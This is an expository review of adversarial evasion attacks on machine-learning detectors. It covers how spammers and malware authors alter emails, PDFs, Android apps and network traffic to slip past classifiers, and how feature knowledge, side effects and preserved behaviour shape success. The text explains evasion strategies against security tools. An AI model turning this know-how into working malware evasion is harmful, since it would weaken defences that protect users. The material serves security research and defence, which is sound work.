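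Tan and colleagues modified existing attacks on two programs, passwd and traceroute, so that the attacks achieved the same ends through different system calls. The shortest unfamiliar sequence in the modified versions was longer than stide's window. If that sequence has length *m* and the window has length *w*, stide can detect the attack only when w ≥ m. A designer can lengthen the window, but this is likely to cause more false alarms, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length and harmless runs will more often contain one that the training data lacked.

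In a feature deletion attack, the attacker leaves out the features that most strongly identify an input as malicious. Suppose a filter gives large weights to a few words, and a spam message scores 3 because "watch" and "buy" contribute 1.5 each. A spammer who drops both words lowers the score to 0. Customers will still understand "timepiece" or a deliberate misspelling, but the filter may have no evidence about either. The attack works because the filter measures particular strings of letters, while the spammer only needs to convey their meaning. Huang and colleagues take such attacks as evidence that selecting the right features is important. Deletion works less well against a feature that the attack needs.

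A detector's blind spot can also hinder an attacker. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors of Windows malware, using attacks that overwrote or added bytes without breaking the program. Each detector received a score from 0 to 1 for how much altered malware it still caught as the number of changed bytes grew. The best detector, with 0.80, used expert-designed features. A neural network that reads only about 100 kilobytes of each file came second with 0.79. Ponte and colleagues suggest that much of the content the attacks added may have fallen outside the part the network reads, so that adding more made no difference.

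Window size can't be the whole explanation, because two other networks that read about 500 kilobytes scored only 0.06 and 0.01, while one that reads about 2 megabytes scored 0.18. The 0.79 may also reflect the attacks more than the network. An attacker who knew about the limit would concentrate on the part of the file that the network reads, and the network could not detect a harmful component outside that part.

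### Keeping the features secret

An attacker has to know or guess what a feature set contains to exploit it deliberately. Huang and colleagues suggest that the features might be secret when designers construct them for one particular problem, or when a selection algorithm picks them from a larger pool. Neither situation applied to their case studies, because the features of both SpamBayes and the PCA detector were public.

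Even where secrecy seems possible, their earlier doubts apply, including that simple features may approximate unusual ones. For example, suppose a filter secretly checks whether "buy" occurs within three words of "now". A spammer who doesn't know about this feature, but avoids both words because they sound like advertising, will still avoid triggering it.

If a classifier runs on customers' own computers, any attacker can get a copy and take it apart to learn its features. Researchers also usually publish the features of the detectors they build, which made one widely cited test of attacker knowledge possible.

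### PDFrate and the value of knowing more

PDFrate is an online service that estimates whether a PDF file contains malware. It uses a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score is the percentage of trees that classify the file as malicious. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate to find out how much an attacker gains from different kinds of knowledge.

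The PDFrate service used 202 features, such as the size of the file, the number of fonts and the number of characters in the author's name. Its developers had publicly described only 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov could raise or lower 35 features and only raise another 33, so they controlled about a third of the total. They changed these features by adding content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers ignored, so the malware still worked.

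They divided knowledge into the same three parts as Huang and colleagues: features, training data and algorithm. An attacker can know much or little about each, which gives eight scenarios. Šrndić and Laskov tested the four in which the attacker knows many of the features, and used substitutes for whatever else was missing:

- An attacker without the training data used about 10,000 other PDF files, collected from a virus-scanning service and from web searches.
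- An attacker who didn't know the algorithm trained a support vector machine, a quite different kind of classifier.

They used two attacks. The mimicry attack copied the feature values of a harmless file onto a malicious one as far as possible. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and submitted the version that did best against their own classifier. The second attack, GD-KDE, gradually changed the malicious file's features to lower its score from a support vector machine, while moving them towards values that are common among harmless files. It needs a score that changes smoothly, so they couldn't use it with a random forest.

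The test files were 100 malicious PDFs from PDFrate's training data, and 97 of them initially scored 100%. When the attacker knew only the features, the mimicry attack reduced the median score to 42% and GD-KDE reduced it to 34%. Mimicry reduced the median to 37% when the attacker also knew the algorithm, and GD-KDE reduced it to 29% when the attacker knew the features and the training data. With all three kinds of knowledge, mimicry reduced it to 28%, only 6 points lower than GD-KDE with the features alone.

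The attackers didn't need good substitutes. The support vector machine trained on the substitute files classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, and it labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files harmless before they were altered. GD-KDE still lowered the median to 34% using this model.

The 67 undisclosed features also seem to have made little difference. Šrndić and Laskov trained their own random forest on PDFrate's training data, using only the 135 features they knew. It predicted a median score of 29% for the altered files, close to PDFrate's 28%. Lacking the right training data led to a larger error in this case. Without it, the same kind of forest predicted 18% for files that PDFrate scored at 37%.

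Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features contributes most to an attack, and that designers of systems like PDFrate must hide a "critical mass" of it. Their experiments only partly support this. They show that knowing the training data and the algorithm adds little once an attacker knows many features. They can't show how an attacker would do without that knowledge of the features, because the attacker has it in all four scenarios. Šrndić and Laskov knew of no technique for an attacker without it and left that case to future work. Hiding a third of the features wasn't enough to protect PDFrate, and the study doesn't show whether hiding two thirds would have been.

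### Carrying an attack from one feature set to another

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker has the wrong feature set, using Android malware and three sets of yes-or-no features. The paper's version of Drebin has 10,000 features, which record details such as the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. APIGraph has 11,912 features and groups functions that do similar jobs. RAMDA has 379 features, which cover part of what Drebin covers.

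The attacker trains an attack program against their own detector, then uses it against a target detector trained on different data. The program can only add code from harmless apps, so it can switch features on but not off. McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of using the program. In the first, the attacker prepares samples that evade their own detector and sends them to the target unchanged. In the second, the attacker keeps modifying a sample and can submit up to 20 versions to the target, learning only whether each one passed. The table shows the share of malware that evaded the target.

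| How the target differs from the attacker's own detector | Ready-made samples | Up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Different training data only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Different type of classifier | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Different feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Different classifier, features and training period | 41.3% | 73.0% |

Having the wrong features lowered the attacker's success rate by about 17 percentage points with ready-made samples and 18 with repeated attempts. For ready-made samples, this was hardly worse than having the wrong type of classifier. Such samples often fail anyway, and four in ten did so even against a target with the same features and type of classifier. The difference is clearer with repeated attempts, because an attacker with the wrong features no longer knows exactly what each change does. If only the classifier differs, the attacker still knows which features each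 piece of code will switch on and only has to find out how many changes the target requires.

Most of the loss occurred in pairs that involved RAMDA, and McFadden and colleagues explain why each direction is difficult. An attacker who moves from a larger feature set to RAMDA makes many changes that RAMDA's 379 features don't record. Of the pieces of code that the attackers could add, 3,143 changed at least one Drebin feature and 4,804 changed at least one APIGraph feature, but only 1,739 changed any RAMDA feature. An attack program trained on RAMDA has learned to use only changes that RAMDA records, which affect a small part of what a target with a larger feature set measures.

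The small feature set had protected the target mainly because the attacker had prepared for a different one, so this result doesn't make a small set a good defence. When the attacker's own detector also used RAMDA, 92.5% of the malware got through, compared with 98.8% for Drebin and 98.3% for APIGraph.

### Learning from the detector's answers

An attacker who receives a verdict on each attempt can discover which changes work without knowing why. Huang and colleagues trace the idea in spam filtering to a 2004 talk by John Graham-Cumming, who suggested training a second spam filter on the target's responses to find the words that the target associated with legitimate mail.

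North and colleagues tested how much such an attacker gains from also seeing the features. Their attacker performed port scans, which probe a machine to learn which of its network services are open. The detectors ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and used 154 features, many of which summarise the attacker's recent connections. They caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of ordinary scans. A learning program then chose the timing, type and size of each probe, and received a reward when the detector labelled the probe normal. The program received no feature values in one setting, the 20 most important in another, and all 154 in a third. The table shows the average share of probes that went undetected near the end of training.

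| Detector | No features visible | 20 features visible | All 154 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Simple neural network | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

Seeing more features helped against the convolutional network but hurt against the decision trees. An attacker could always ignore information about the trees, so the worse result probably came from how much the program had to learn. It had the same 10,000 probes to learn from in every setting, and a program that sees no features has a simpler task because it only has to find one kind of probe that usually works. The 61.9% is also an unstable average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

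Even the attacker that saw no features knew something about them, because North and colleagues had given the program control over timing, type and size, which a network detector is likely to measure. According to Biggio and Roli, every attacker has this kind of rough knowledge. The program also needed thousands of verdicts from a detector that never changed, which few real defenders would provide. North and colleagues also warn that a probe can escape detection without the attacker learning anything useful about the port, so the percentages overstate how well a real scan would do.

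### Which missing features matter

The number of features an attacker doesn't know is a poor measure of how well a model is protected. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) compares attackers who know only 7 of a model's 11 features. When these were the 7 most predictive, the attack worked slightly better than one with full knowledge of the model. When they were the 7 least predictive, it was clearly weaker, though still fairly effective. The models tested predict quantities and their uncertainty, so the result may not carry over exactly to malware detectors. It is consistent, however, with *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025), which states that for an attack to transfer from one intrusion detector to another, the two should have overlapping features and give those features similar importance.

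An approximate feature set is therefore often enough when it includes the features that most influence the classifier, or when the attacker's changes also affect the unknown features. Features in the same file or message often change together. Adding pages to a PDF makes it larger, for instance, so an attacker imitating a long document will change the file size without needing to know that the detector measures it. The accuracy of the approximation matters even less when the attacker can see the target's verdicts. McFadden and colleagues' attacker did better with the wrong features and 20 attempts (78.8%) than with the right features and a single ready-made sample (59.4%).

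Not knowing the target's features seriously hinders an attacker who gets no verdicts when the target relies heavily on features that the attacker's changes don't affect. How much this protects the defender depends on the application. A success rate of 42.5% with ready-made samples is high enough for someone who sends out malware by the thousand, but it could deter an intruder who has one chance to enter a particular network and would lose it by raising an alarm.

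## From a feature vector back to a real object

An attacker who knows an email filter's features and weights can calculate a vector that the filter would pass, but must then write an email that the filter converts into that vector. Huang and colleagues raise this difficulty in section 4.1.2 of their paper. Until then, the theory of evasion, including their own, had assumed that an attacker could submit any point in the feature space and learn its label. Even an attacker who knows the feature map, which converts emails into points, may struggle to design an email that maps to the right point, because many emails can share one point and some points match no email. Huang and colleagues left the question of how to invert the map to future research.

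Researchers now use the term "inverse feature-mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding a real object that has a chosen feature vector. Because of this difficulty, an attack that works on vectors may be impossible to carry out with real objects.

### Many objects for one vector, or none

The filter in the earlier example checks a message for only five words, "buy", "invoice", "meeting", "now" and "watch". Every message that contains "invoice" and "meeting" but none of the other three has the vector (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Some of these messages are letters from accountants, and some could be watch advertisements that say "timepiece" instead of "watch". A spammer who wants this vector has many messages to choose from and needs only one that still sells something.

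Now suppose the filter also counts the words in the message. The vector (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1) would describe a one-word message that contains two different words, which nobody can write. An attack program that treats the six numbers as independent could easily produce it.

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the feature map φ is in most cases neither one-to-one nor onto, so it has no inverse. Two different objects can have the same vector, and a vector may not belong to any object.

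Sometimes the vector belongs to a real object that the attacker can't use. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, give the example of a malicious Android app that uses one of the phone's sensors. An attacker can freely change the sensor's feature from 1 to 0 in the vector, but making that change in the app means deleting the sensor, which may disable the malicious activity.

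Some feature maps, usually including those for images, have no inverse but are differentiable. Small changes to the object then change the features smoothly, so the attacker can calculate which changes will lower the score. For software, φ is typically not differentiable either, because a program either contains an instruction or doesn't, so the attacker has to search. One kind of search starts from the desired feature vector and looks for program changes that lead towards it. Another tries changes more or less at random and keeps those that help.

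The first kind of search relies on an approximate inverse. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, write the approximation as φ̃⁻¹ and state its defect in one line:

φ(φ̃⁻¹(x′)) ≠ x′.

If the attacker converts the target vector x′ into an object and then measures that object's features, the result differs from x′. The same happened in Šrndić and Laskov's attack on PDFrate, which still succeeded because an attacker doesn't have to match x′ exactly and only needs a vector that the classifier labels harmless.

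### Four constraints on the altered object

Pierazzi and colleagues write T for a sequence of changes that turns the original object z into an altered object T(z). They require T(z) to satisfy four kinds of constraint, which they say any study of such attacks should spell out:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding to a program without removing anything from it.
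- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do what the original did. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so the definition uses a set of tests: two objects count as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in the set.
- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the object must take it for an ordinary member of its kind. Checking this usually takes human judgement.
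- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes must survive any cleaning that takes place before the classifier sees the object, such as compressing an image or stripping unused code from a program.

Suppose a spammer pads a message with ordinary words in a colour that readers can't see. The spammer can make this change because they control the content, and it preserves the sales pitch. The message will look plausible to a recipient unless they select the text and reveal the hidden words. The padding does not survive preprocessing if the filter discards invisible text before looking for words.

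Preserved behaviour is defined relative to a set of tests, so a claim that an attack preserves behaviour is only as strong as those tests. If the only test is whether an app starts, an attack could break everything else the app does and still pass.

Pierazzi and colleagues define robustness to preprocessing as A(T(z)) = T(z), where A is the cleaning step. Read literally, this requires cleaning to leave the altered object T(z) unchanged. But MP3 compression changes almost any recording, and Pierazzi and colleagues still list an attack on speech recognition as robust to it. An attacker only needs the classifier to still give the wrong label after cleaning, or g(φ(A(T(z)))) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants.

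They write Γ for all four constraints together and Ω for the limits on changes to the vector, such as a mutability mask or a set of bounds. In their scheme Γ determines Ω, since the changes an attacker can make to objects determine which vectors the attacker can produce. Ω is usually looser than Γ because some constraints have no counterpart in the vector. For example, an attacker may need to keep a program about as large as harmless ones, but a limit on the vector can't express this if the classifier doesn't measure size.

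### Side-effect features

An attacker who adds something to a program often has to add other things to keep the program valid. A call to a system function needs suitable inputs, and it may depend on further code that the attacker must import. Each of these can change a feature that the attacker had no wish to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call such features side-effect features and write η for the unintended change to the vector. If the original vector is x and the attacker wants to change it by δ, the altered object has the vector

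φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

They compare η to a projection in numerical optimisation, which moves an optimiser back to a permitted point after it steps outside the permitted region. Similarly, the attacker first calculates an ideal vector, which may not correspond to any working program, and must then accept one that does. The comparison is loose because a projection normally goes to the nearest permitted point, whereas the attacker has to accept whatever feature changes the added material causes.

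A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a linear classifier flags programs that score above 0, and a malicious program scores 1.9. The attacker can add components from harmless programs, each with a feature worth −1.0. Two additions would lower the score to −0.1. But suppose each component also drags in features worth +0.7, so that it lowers the score by only 0.3. If every component brings its own side effects, the attacker needs seven additions:

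1.9 − 7 × (1.0 − 0.7) = −0.2.

If all the components drag in the same features, and these are yes-or-no features, the attacker pays the 0.7 only once. Three additions are then enough:

1.9 + 0.7 − 3 × 1.0 = −0.4.

If the malicious program already had those features, the component adds no side effects, and two additions are enough. As Pierazzi and colleagues point out, the same component can therefore have different side effects in different programs. Side effects can also help the attacker. If the extra features were worth −1.0 instead of +0.7, a single addition would bring the score to −0.1.

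Side effects are most likely to undo an attack that only just crosses the threshold. In the example, an attacker who planned two additions and expected a score of −0.1 would end up at 0.6 if the additions shared one set of side effects and at 1.3 if they did not. Attackers can allow for this by aiming well past the threshold, but they cannot do better than the best vector that Ω permits, because the altered object's own vector is also one that Ω permits.

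Pierazzi and colleagues considered it generally infeasible to calculate the exact effect of side-effect features in advance. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, show that it is possible for Drebin, the Android detector with yes-or-no features. They use a matrix E with one row for each feature and one column for each change that the attacker could make. An entry is 1 if the change switches the feature on, −1 if it switches the feature off and 0 if it does neither. If t is a list of ones and zeros that marks the chosen changes, the new vector is

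x′ = x + Π(Et),

where Π corrects values that the feature cannot take. With three components that share a side effect, Et contains a 3 in the shared row, and Π reduces it to 1. This is why the shared side effect costs 0.7 in the example and not 2.1. For a linear classifier with weights w, the product wᵀE gives the net effect of each change on its own, which is −0.3 for every component in the example. An attacker who looked only at the weights would see −1.0.

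### When does a real attack exist?

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about the relation between attacks on vectors and attacks on objects. Both use a function f that is negative when the classifier gives the label t that the attacker wants. If hᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for label i, then

f(x) = max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(x), minus hₜ(x).

With only two labels, f can simply be the malicious score from the example.

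The first theorem gives a necessary condition. An altered object that satisfies Γ and gets the label t can exist only if some permitted change to the vector would also get that label:

there is a δ that satisfies Ω, with f(x + δ) < 0.

To prove this, suppose such an object exists. Its feature vector differs from x by some change δ. Since the object is valid and Γ determines Ω, δ must satisfy Ω. So a successful δ exists.

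If no permitted change to the vector works, a tester can use this theorem to rule out real attacks without building any. But this conclusion depends on Ω including everything a real attacker can do. Suppose a tester ignores side effects and assumes that the attacker in the example can add only one component. The attacker's best score is then 0.9, so the tester concludes that the classifier is safe. If a real attacker can add two components without side effects, the score falls to −0.1. The theorem still holds, but the tester's Ω was too restrictive. Zaro's exact search over permitted changes to network flows likewise depends on its mask.

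Limits that are too loose can cause the opposite error, where the tester finds a successful vector that no object has. A cautious defender may prefer such false alarms. When Li and colleagues train their Android detector on altered vectors, they deliberately relax the limits that side effects impose. On one of their two datasets, the detector stayed at least 83.45% accurate under 27 attacks, except under a mimicry attack that drew on several harmless apps.

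Some defences that learn from altered vectors do less well. Berger and colleagues retrained three Android detectors, once on altered vectors and once on apps that an attack had changed, then tested both versions against real altered apps. The gap between the two versions reached 96%, and retraining on vectors sometimes left a detector worse than before. This result is consistent with the first theorem, which requires that no permitted δ works. Retraining on the output of one attack shows at most that this attack no longer finds a δ that works.

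The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if a successful δ exists and, in addition, the attacker can bring about every permitted change exactly:

for every δ that satisfies Ω, there is a T such that T(z) satisfies Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

The proof assumes that the attacker can change each feature by any amount without changing the others. The attacker can then apply the successful δ one feature at a time.

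This condition is much stronger than an attacker needs. One successful object is enough, regardless of the rest of the feature space. In the example, the attacker can never switch on the −1.0 feature without also switching on the +0.7 features, so the condition fails, but the attack still works after three or seven additions.

Pierazzi and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that a suitable transformation might exist but the attacker might never discover it. If every change is achievable, the attacker can build whatever solution the calculation on vectors produces. That is a good reason to study the strong condition, but the theorem is about whether an attack exists, not how easily an attacker can find one. Pierazzi and colleagues also offer a milder version of the condition, in which an attacker who can freely control only some features restricts the search to those and will succeed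 if some solution changes only them.

Most real cases fall between the two theorems: a successful vector exists, but the attacker can bring about only some changes. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, describes this situation directly in terms of programs. Let V(m) be the set of all variants of a malicious program m that still do their job, and let D be a detector that outputs 1 for malware and 0 for harmless software. The variants that evade the detector form the set

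E(m, D) = { m′ in V(m) : D(m′) = 0 },

and this set may be empty. Suppose a piece of malware makes money by sending text messages to expensive numbers, and the detector flags every app that sends such messages. A vector with that feature switched off would pass, so the first theorem's condition holds. But no variant that still makes money in this way can have that vector.

Rullo's argument shows that the set can be empty, but not that it often is. An empty set also doesn't always mean the detector is good, since a detector that flags every program can't be evaded either. The detector in the example would wrongly flag any legitimate app that sends messages to the same numbers. Only experiments can show how often working variants get past a useful detector.

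### The 2020 Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues ran such an experiment on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, and the conference version of their paper appeared in 2020. They labelled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that submits a file to dozens of commercial scanners. They counted an app as harmless if no scanner flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and discarded those in between. This left 152,632 harmless apps and 17,625 malicious ones. They used a random two-thirds for training and the rest for testing.

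They attacked two linear classifiers that use Drebin's features, the original and a hardened version called Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. In keeping with Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker knew everything about both classifiers. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin detected 5,330 before any attack and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. For each classifier, they altered only the apps it had detected.

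The attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and made sure the new code never ran. To account for side effects, it first put each piece into a nearly empty app, recorded which features appeared, and discarded the piece if those features looked malicious on balance. For each malicious app, it then chose pieces starting with those that would lower the app's score most, skipping any that would add more than one new permission or any permission Android classes as dangerous. One version of the attack stopped as soon as the app was classified as harmless, and another continued until the app's score was typical of harmless apps.

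Every app that they managed to build evaded its classifier, in all four combinations of classifier and attack. Changing an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The 100% success rate leaves out apps that the software for editing them failed to produce:

| Classifier | Just past the threshold | Typical of harmless apps |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 89.5% built | 85.0% built |
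| Sec-SVM | 80.4% built | 73.3% built |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool rather than to a theoretical obstacle. Still, the failures became more common as the attack had to add more code, and an attacker using the same tool would have faced them too. The success rates in the table count failed builds as failed attacks.

The experiment also shows that the second theorem's condition matters little in practice. The attacker could not change features one at a time or avoid side effects, but evasion succeeded whenever the tool worked.

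The evidence that the altered apps still worked was weaker. Pierazzi and colleagues argued that their method preserves the malicious behaviour "by construction", because the code it adds never runs. They also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They described this as a smoke test, which can reveal that an app is fundamentally broken but cannot check everything it does.

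### Apps that evade detection but no longer work

In June 2026, Scano and colleagues ran the published code of the 2020 attack on 100 malicious apps. It built 4 altered apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and none of the 4 ran properly. The researchers traced the failed builds to a conflict between the added code and the editing tool. After a small repair, all 100 apps could be built and installed, but none of the 50 they tested more closely would run, because Android rejected some of the material the tool had added. After a second repair, all 50 ran.

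Scano and colleagues' figure of 4 in 100 shows how well the published code works for someone else six years later, but it doesn't show that the builds reported in 2020 had failed. They found that the attack's success depended heavily on the versions of several tools, and they had to try various settings even after contacting the original team. The apps that installed but would not run are more worrying, because checking only installation would have missed them.

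This is their main complaint about earlier work. Some teams tested only whether they could rebuild an app, and most of the others tested only whether it installed or started. Malicious code often runs in the background with nothing visible on the screen, so an app can pass all these tests even if its malicious code no longer works.

Their own test has three stages. First, they install the original and altered versions of the app on a real phone and let a program operate each for four minutes, using the same strategy. Next, they check the phone's logs for fatal errors. Finally, they record which security-sensitive system functions each version calls. The altered version must call every function that the original called, and code that should never run must not appear in the logs.

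| Attack | Built and installed | No fatal errors | Same sensitive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, as published | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker (2026) | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

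The table's figure of 32 of 50 for the fully repaired attack matches the results table in *DroidBreaker*, but the paper's text gives 38. For ADE, the apps were ones its authors had already released, because ADE's code produced no working build from the new data. The AdvDroidZero figures are averages over two datasets.

These rates make some attacks look weaker. AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin with 84% of apps on one dataset when it could submit up to 40 versions of each. Scano and colleagues estimate that its success rate drops to 48% when apps that no longer work are counted as failures. The rate for their own attack drops from 94% to 86%. They multiply the evasion rate by the share of apps that still work, which assumes that whether an app evades detection is independent of whether it still works.

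They also compared the 2020 attack's expected side effects with its actual ones. Against Drebin, the attack was expected to change an average of 5.0 features per app but changed 20.7. Against Sec-SVM, it was expected to change 13.3 but changed 26.6. The estimates included features in the chosen pieces of code but not those that the editing tool added along with them. DroidBreaker makes smaller and more selective changes. It needed to change an average of 1.0 feature against Drebin and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, the same as an attack that edits the vector directly. For these two classifiers, η almost disappeared once the attackers chose their changes carefully, so the large side effects in 2020 came from one method of altering apps rather than from Android software itself.

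### How reliable are the tests?

Malware may behave differently from one run to the next because of timing, chance or a server that fails to answer, so a difference between two runs doesn't always mean that an attack has broken the program. *Tarallo* (2025) describes running each original and each altered Windows malware program five times. Behaviour matched in 89% of cases, and some of the remaining differences may have been chance variation. The same could be true of some of the 18 apps that failed the last stage after the second repair. Running each original app twice and comparing the two runs would show how many.

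Tests can also err in the attacker's favour. An altered app might call the same functions as the original but pass on the wrong data, and a four-minute test may be too short for malware that waits a day before it acts.

Adding content to a program can break it without changing any of its code. *PhantomCall* (2026) reports that 147 of 1,706 altered Windows programs (8.6%) failed a test of preserved behaviour. For two of the detectors, most of the failures involved programs that read extra data from fixed positions in their own file. The attack had moved that data without changing it, so the programs read from the wrong place.

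This matters for attacks that claim to preserve behaviour because they only add material. McFadden and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, made this claim in August 2026, two months after *DroidBreaker*. They treat the added code as plausible because it comes from real, harmless apps, and behaviour as preserved because nothing is removed. Their attacker's mean success rate of 78.8%, across seven detectors and three feature sets, depends on the modified apps still working. If only 64% of them did, as in the fully repaired 2020 attack, the rate would fall to about 50%. The actual rate may well be higher, since a different implementation would not necessarily have the same faults.

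### Does an attack have to look plausible?

Scano and colleagues accept the first two constraints, that changes must be possible and that the malware must still work. They don't think an attack must also satisfy the other two.

They argue that preprocessing steps that clean an app's code appear mostly in papers on designing attacks. They know of no machine-learning malware detector that removes unused code before classifying an app. Finding such code reliably is hard, and a tool that removed the wrong parts would introduce errors. A change that such preprocessing would undo therefore still works against the detectors people use.

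On plausibility, they point out that an attacker doesn't need to fool a human analyst to get past a detector. They also doubt that earlier attacks met the plausibility requirement. Nobody had asked analysts whether the altered apps of 2020 looked normal, and hiding code behind conditions that never hold is itself a form of disguise, which an analyst might find suspicious.

The argument is convincing when nobody checks what an automatic filter lets through. If analysts look only at apps that the detector has flagged, they will never see one that evades it. The argument is weaker when a person sees the object anyway, for instance when an app store has human reviewers. Spam recipients also see the message, and the spammer has to keep it plausible to them because an absurd message won't sell anything.

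The point about preprocessing applies to detectors as they are now, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues were asking how long an attack would keep working. When designers improve a detector, they usually start by removing the features that a simple cleaning step can eliminate, so an attack that depends on those features may soon stop working. Researchers can therefore ignore cleaning steps that a detector doesn't use when they study whether it is vulnerable today, but not when they study whether the vulnerability is hard to fix.

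Commercial scanners offer a partial check, because they may combine machine learning with other methods. Scano and colleagues submitted their apps to VirusTotal, where on average 27% of about 70 scanners flagged the originals. Re-signing the apps with a new digital certificate alone reduced this to 22%, and the full attack reduced it to 13%, or roughly nine scanners per app. Pierazzi and colleagues labeled an app as malware if at least four scanners detected it, so the average altered app would still count as malicious by their rule.

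### Image files and printed objects

Image files come close to meeting the second theorem's condition, because an attacker who can edit the file can set any pixel to any permitted value without affecting the others. Pierazzi and colleagues name images as a domain where the condition holds, and list no side effects for attacks on them. The permitted values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker who wants to change a pixel from 120 to 120.4 must use 120 or 121 instead. Limits on the total change keep the picture looking the same to people.

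All this assumes that the attacker supplies the file. If the classifier takes its own photograph, the attacker controls an object in front of the camera rather than the pixels themselves. Pierazzi and colleagues include an attack of this kind on face recognition, in which the attacker wears printed eyeglass frames. The pattern on the frames can use only colours that a printer can reproduce, has to work when the wearer's head turns, and needs smooth transitions between colours to pass for ordinary glasses. Even so, the attack could fail in certain lighting or at certain distances from the camera.

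The wearer also has no control over pixels that show the wall behind them, and a change in the light alters many pixels at once. If c stands for the conditions under which the camera takes the picture, the classifier sees c(z) and not the object z itself. The attacker needs one object for which

g(φ(c(z))) = t

under most of the conditions that are likely to occur. With a file, the attacker has to find only one set of pixels that works.

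Pierazzi and colleagues list zero side effects for both the glasses and image files. That is reasonable if the object is the printed pattern, whose colours the attacker chooses, but it doesn't describe the photograph, because the printer, the light and the lens all change the values the attacker chose.

The same division exists for audio. The attack on speech recognition that survived MP3 compression worked when the recognizer received the audio as a file, but it was not robust when a loudspeaker played the recording to a microphone across a room.

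## Rules that tie features together

The Android researchers could build an altered app and run it. Researchers who study network traffic or loans often can't do an equivalent test, because many public datasets contain only feature vectors, without the packets or application forms behind them. They can still check whether the features in an altered vector are consistent with each other. For example, a flow's average packet size can't be larger than its maximum packet size.

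### Records that could belong to nobody

A rule between features is a statement about the values of two or more features that holds for every real object in a domain, whoever produced it. For example:

- Only TCP traffic has TCP flags, so a flow that uses UDP, another transport protocol, must have zeros in those columns.
- An average lies between the minimum and the maximum of the same quantity.
- The host name in a web address is never longer than the whole address.
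- A payment card has exactly one type. Classifiers usually store a category as several yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value, and exactly one of them must contain a 1. An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can produce a card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard.

Rules that tie features together differ from limits on which features an attacker can change. Suppose a loan applicant has five debts and an attack changes the number to two. The applicant can't make this change, but the altered record could belong to someone else. If the attack instead gives the applicant 12 open credit accounts out of a total of 8, the record can't belong to anyone. A mutability mask can block the change to the debts, but it can't express the rule about accounts, because each number is possible on its own.

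Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, use a rule from lending that connects four features. For a loan of L over *t* months at a monthly interest rate *r*, the monthly instalment is

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, (1 + r)ᵗ is about 1.431, so the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.431 / 0.431, or about 332. An attacker who lowers the amount to 9,000 must also lower the instalment to about 299. Keeping the instalment at 332 would imply an interest rate of about 1.6% a month, but the lender sets the rate. The forced change in the instalment can help or hinder the attack, as side-effect features can in an Android app.

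Attacks designed for images ignore such rules. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) adapted one to a neural network that detects malicious internet domains, and it succeeded 98% of the time. In one of the altered records they print, only one computer had contacted the domain. The attack raised the number of connections from 15 to 233.56 and the average per computer to 59.94, although with one computer the total and the average must be equal. It also gave the ratio of bytes received to bytes sent a minimum of 119.12, an average of 204.01 and a maximum of 240.02. These are in the right order, but with one computer they must all be equal. Their corrected version changes the average number of connections to 233.56, which makes it equal the total, but the number of connections is still not a whole number.

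### Learning the rules from examples

Writing down every rule by hand takes time and expert knowledge. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the rules from data instead, using an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every rule it can express and deletes any that a real example breaks.

Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features. These could stand for whether a flow uses TCP and whether it has TCP flags. Four rules are possible, and the data contain two flows, one with neither property and one with both:

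| Possible rule | Flow with neither | Flow with both | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP or flags | Breaks it | Obeys it | Deleted |
| TCP or no flags | Obeys it | Obeys it | Kept |
| No TCP or flags | Obeys it | Obeys it | Kept |
| No TCP or no flags | Obeys it | Breaks it | Deleted |

The two surviving rules mean that a flow has flags if and only if it uses TCP. The algorithm didn't need examples of impossible flows, which real datasets don't contain.

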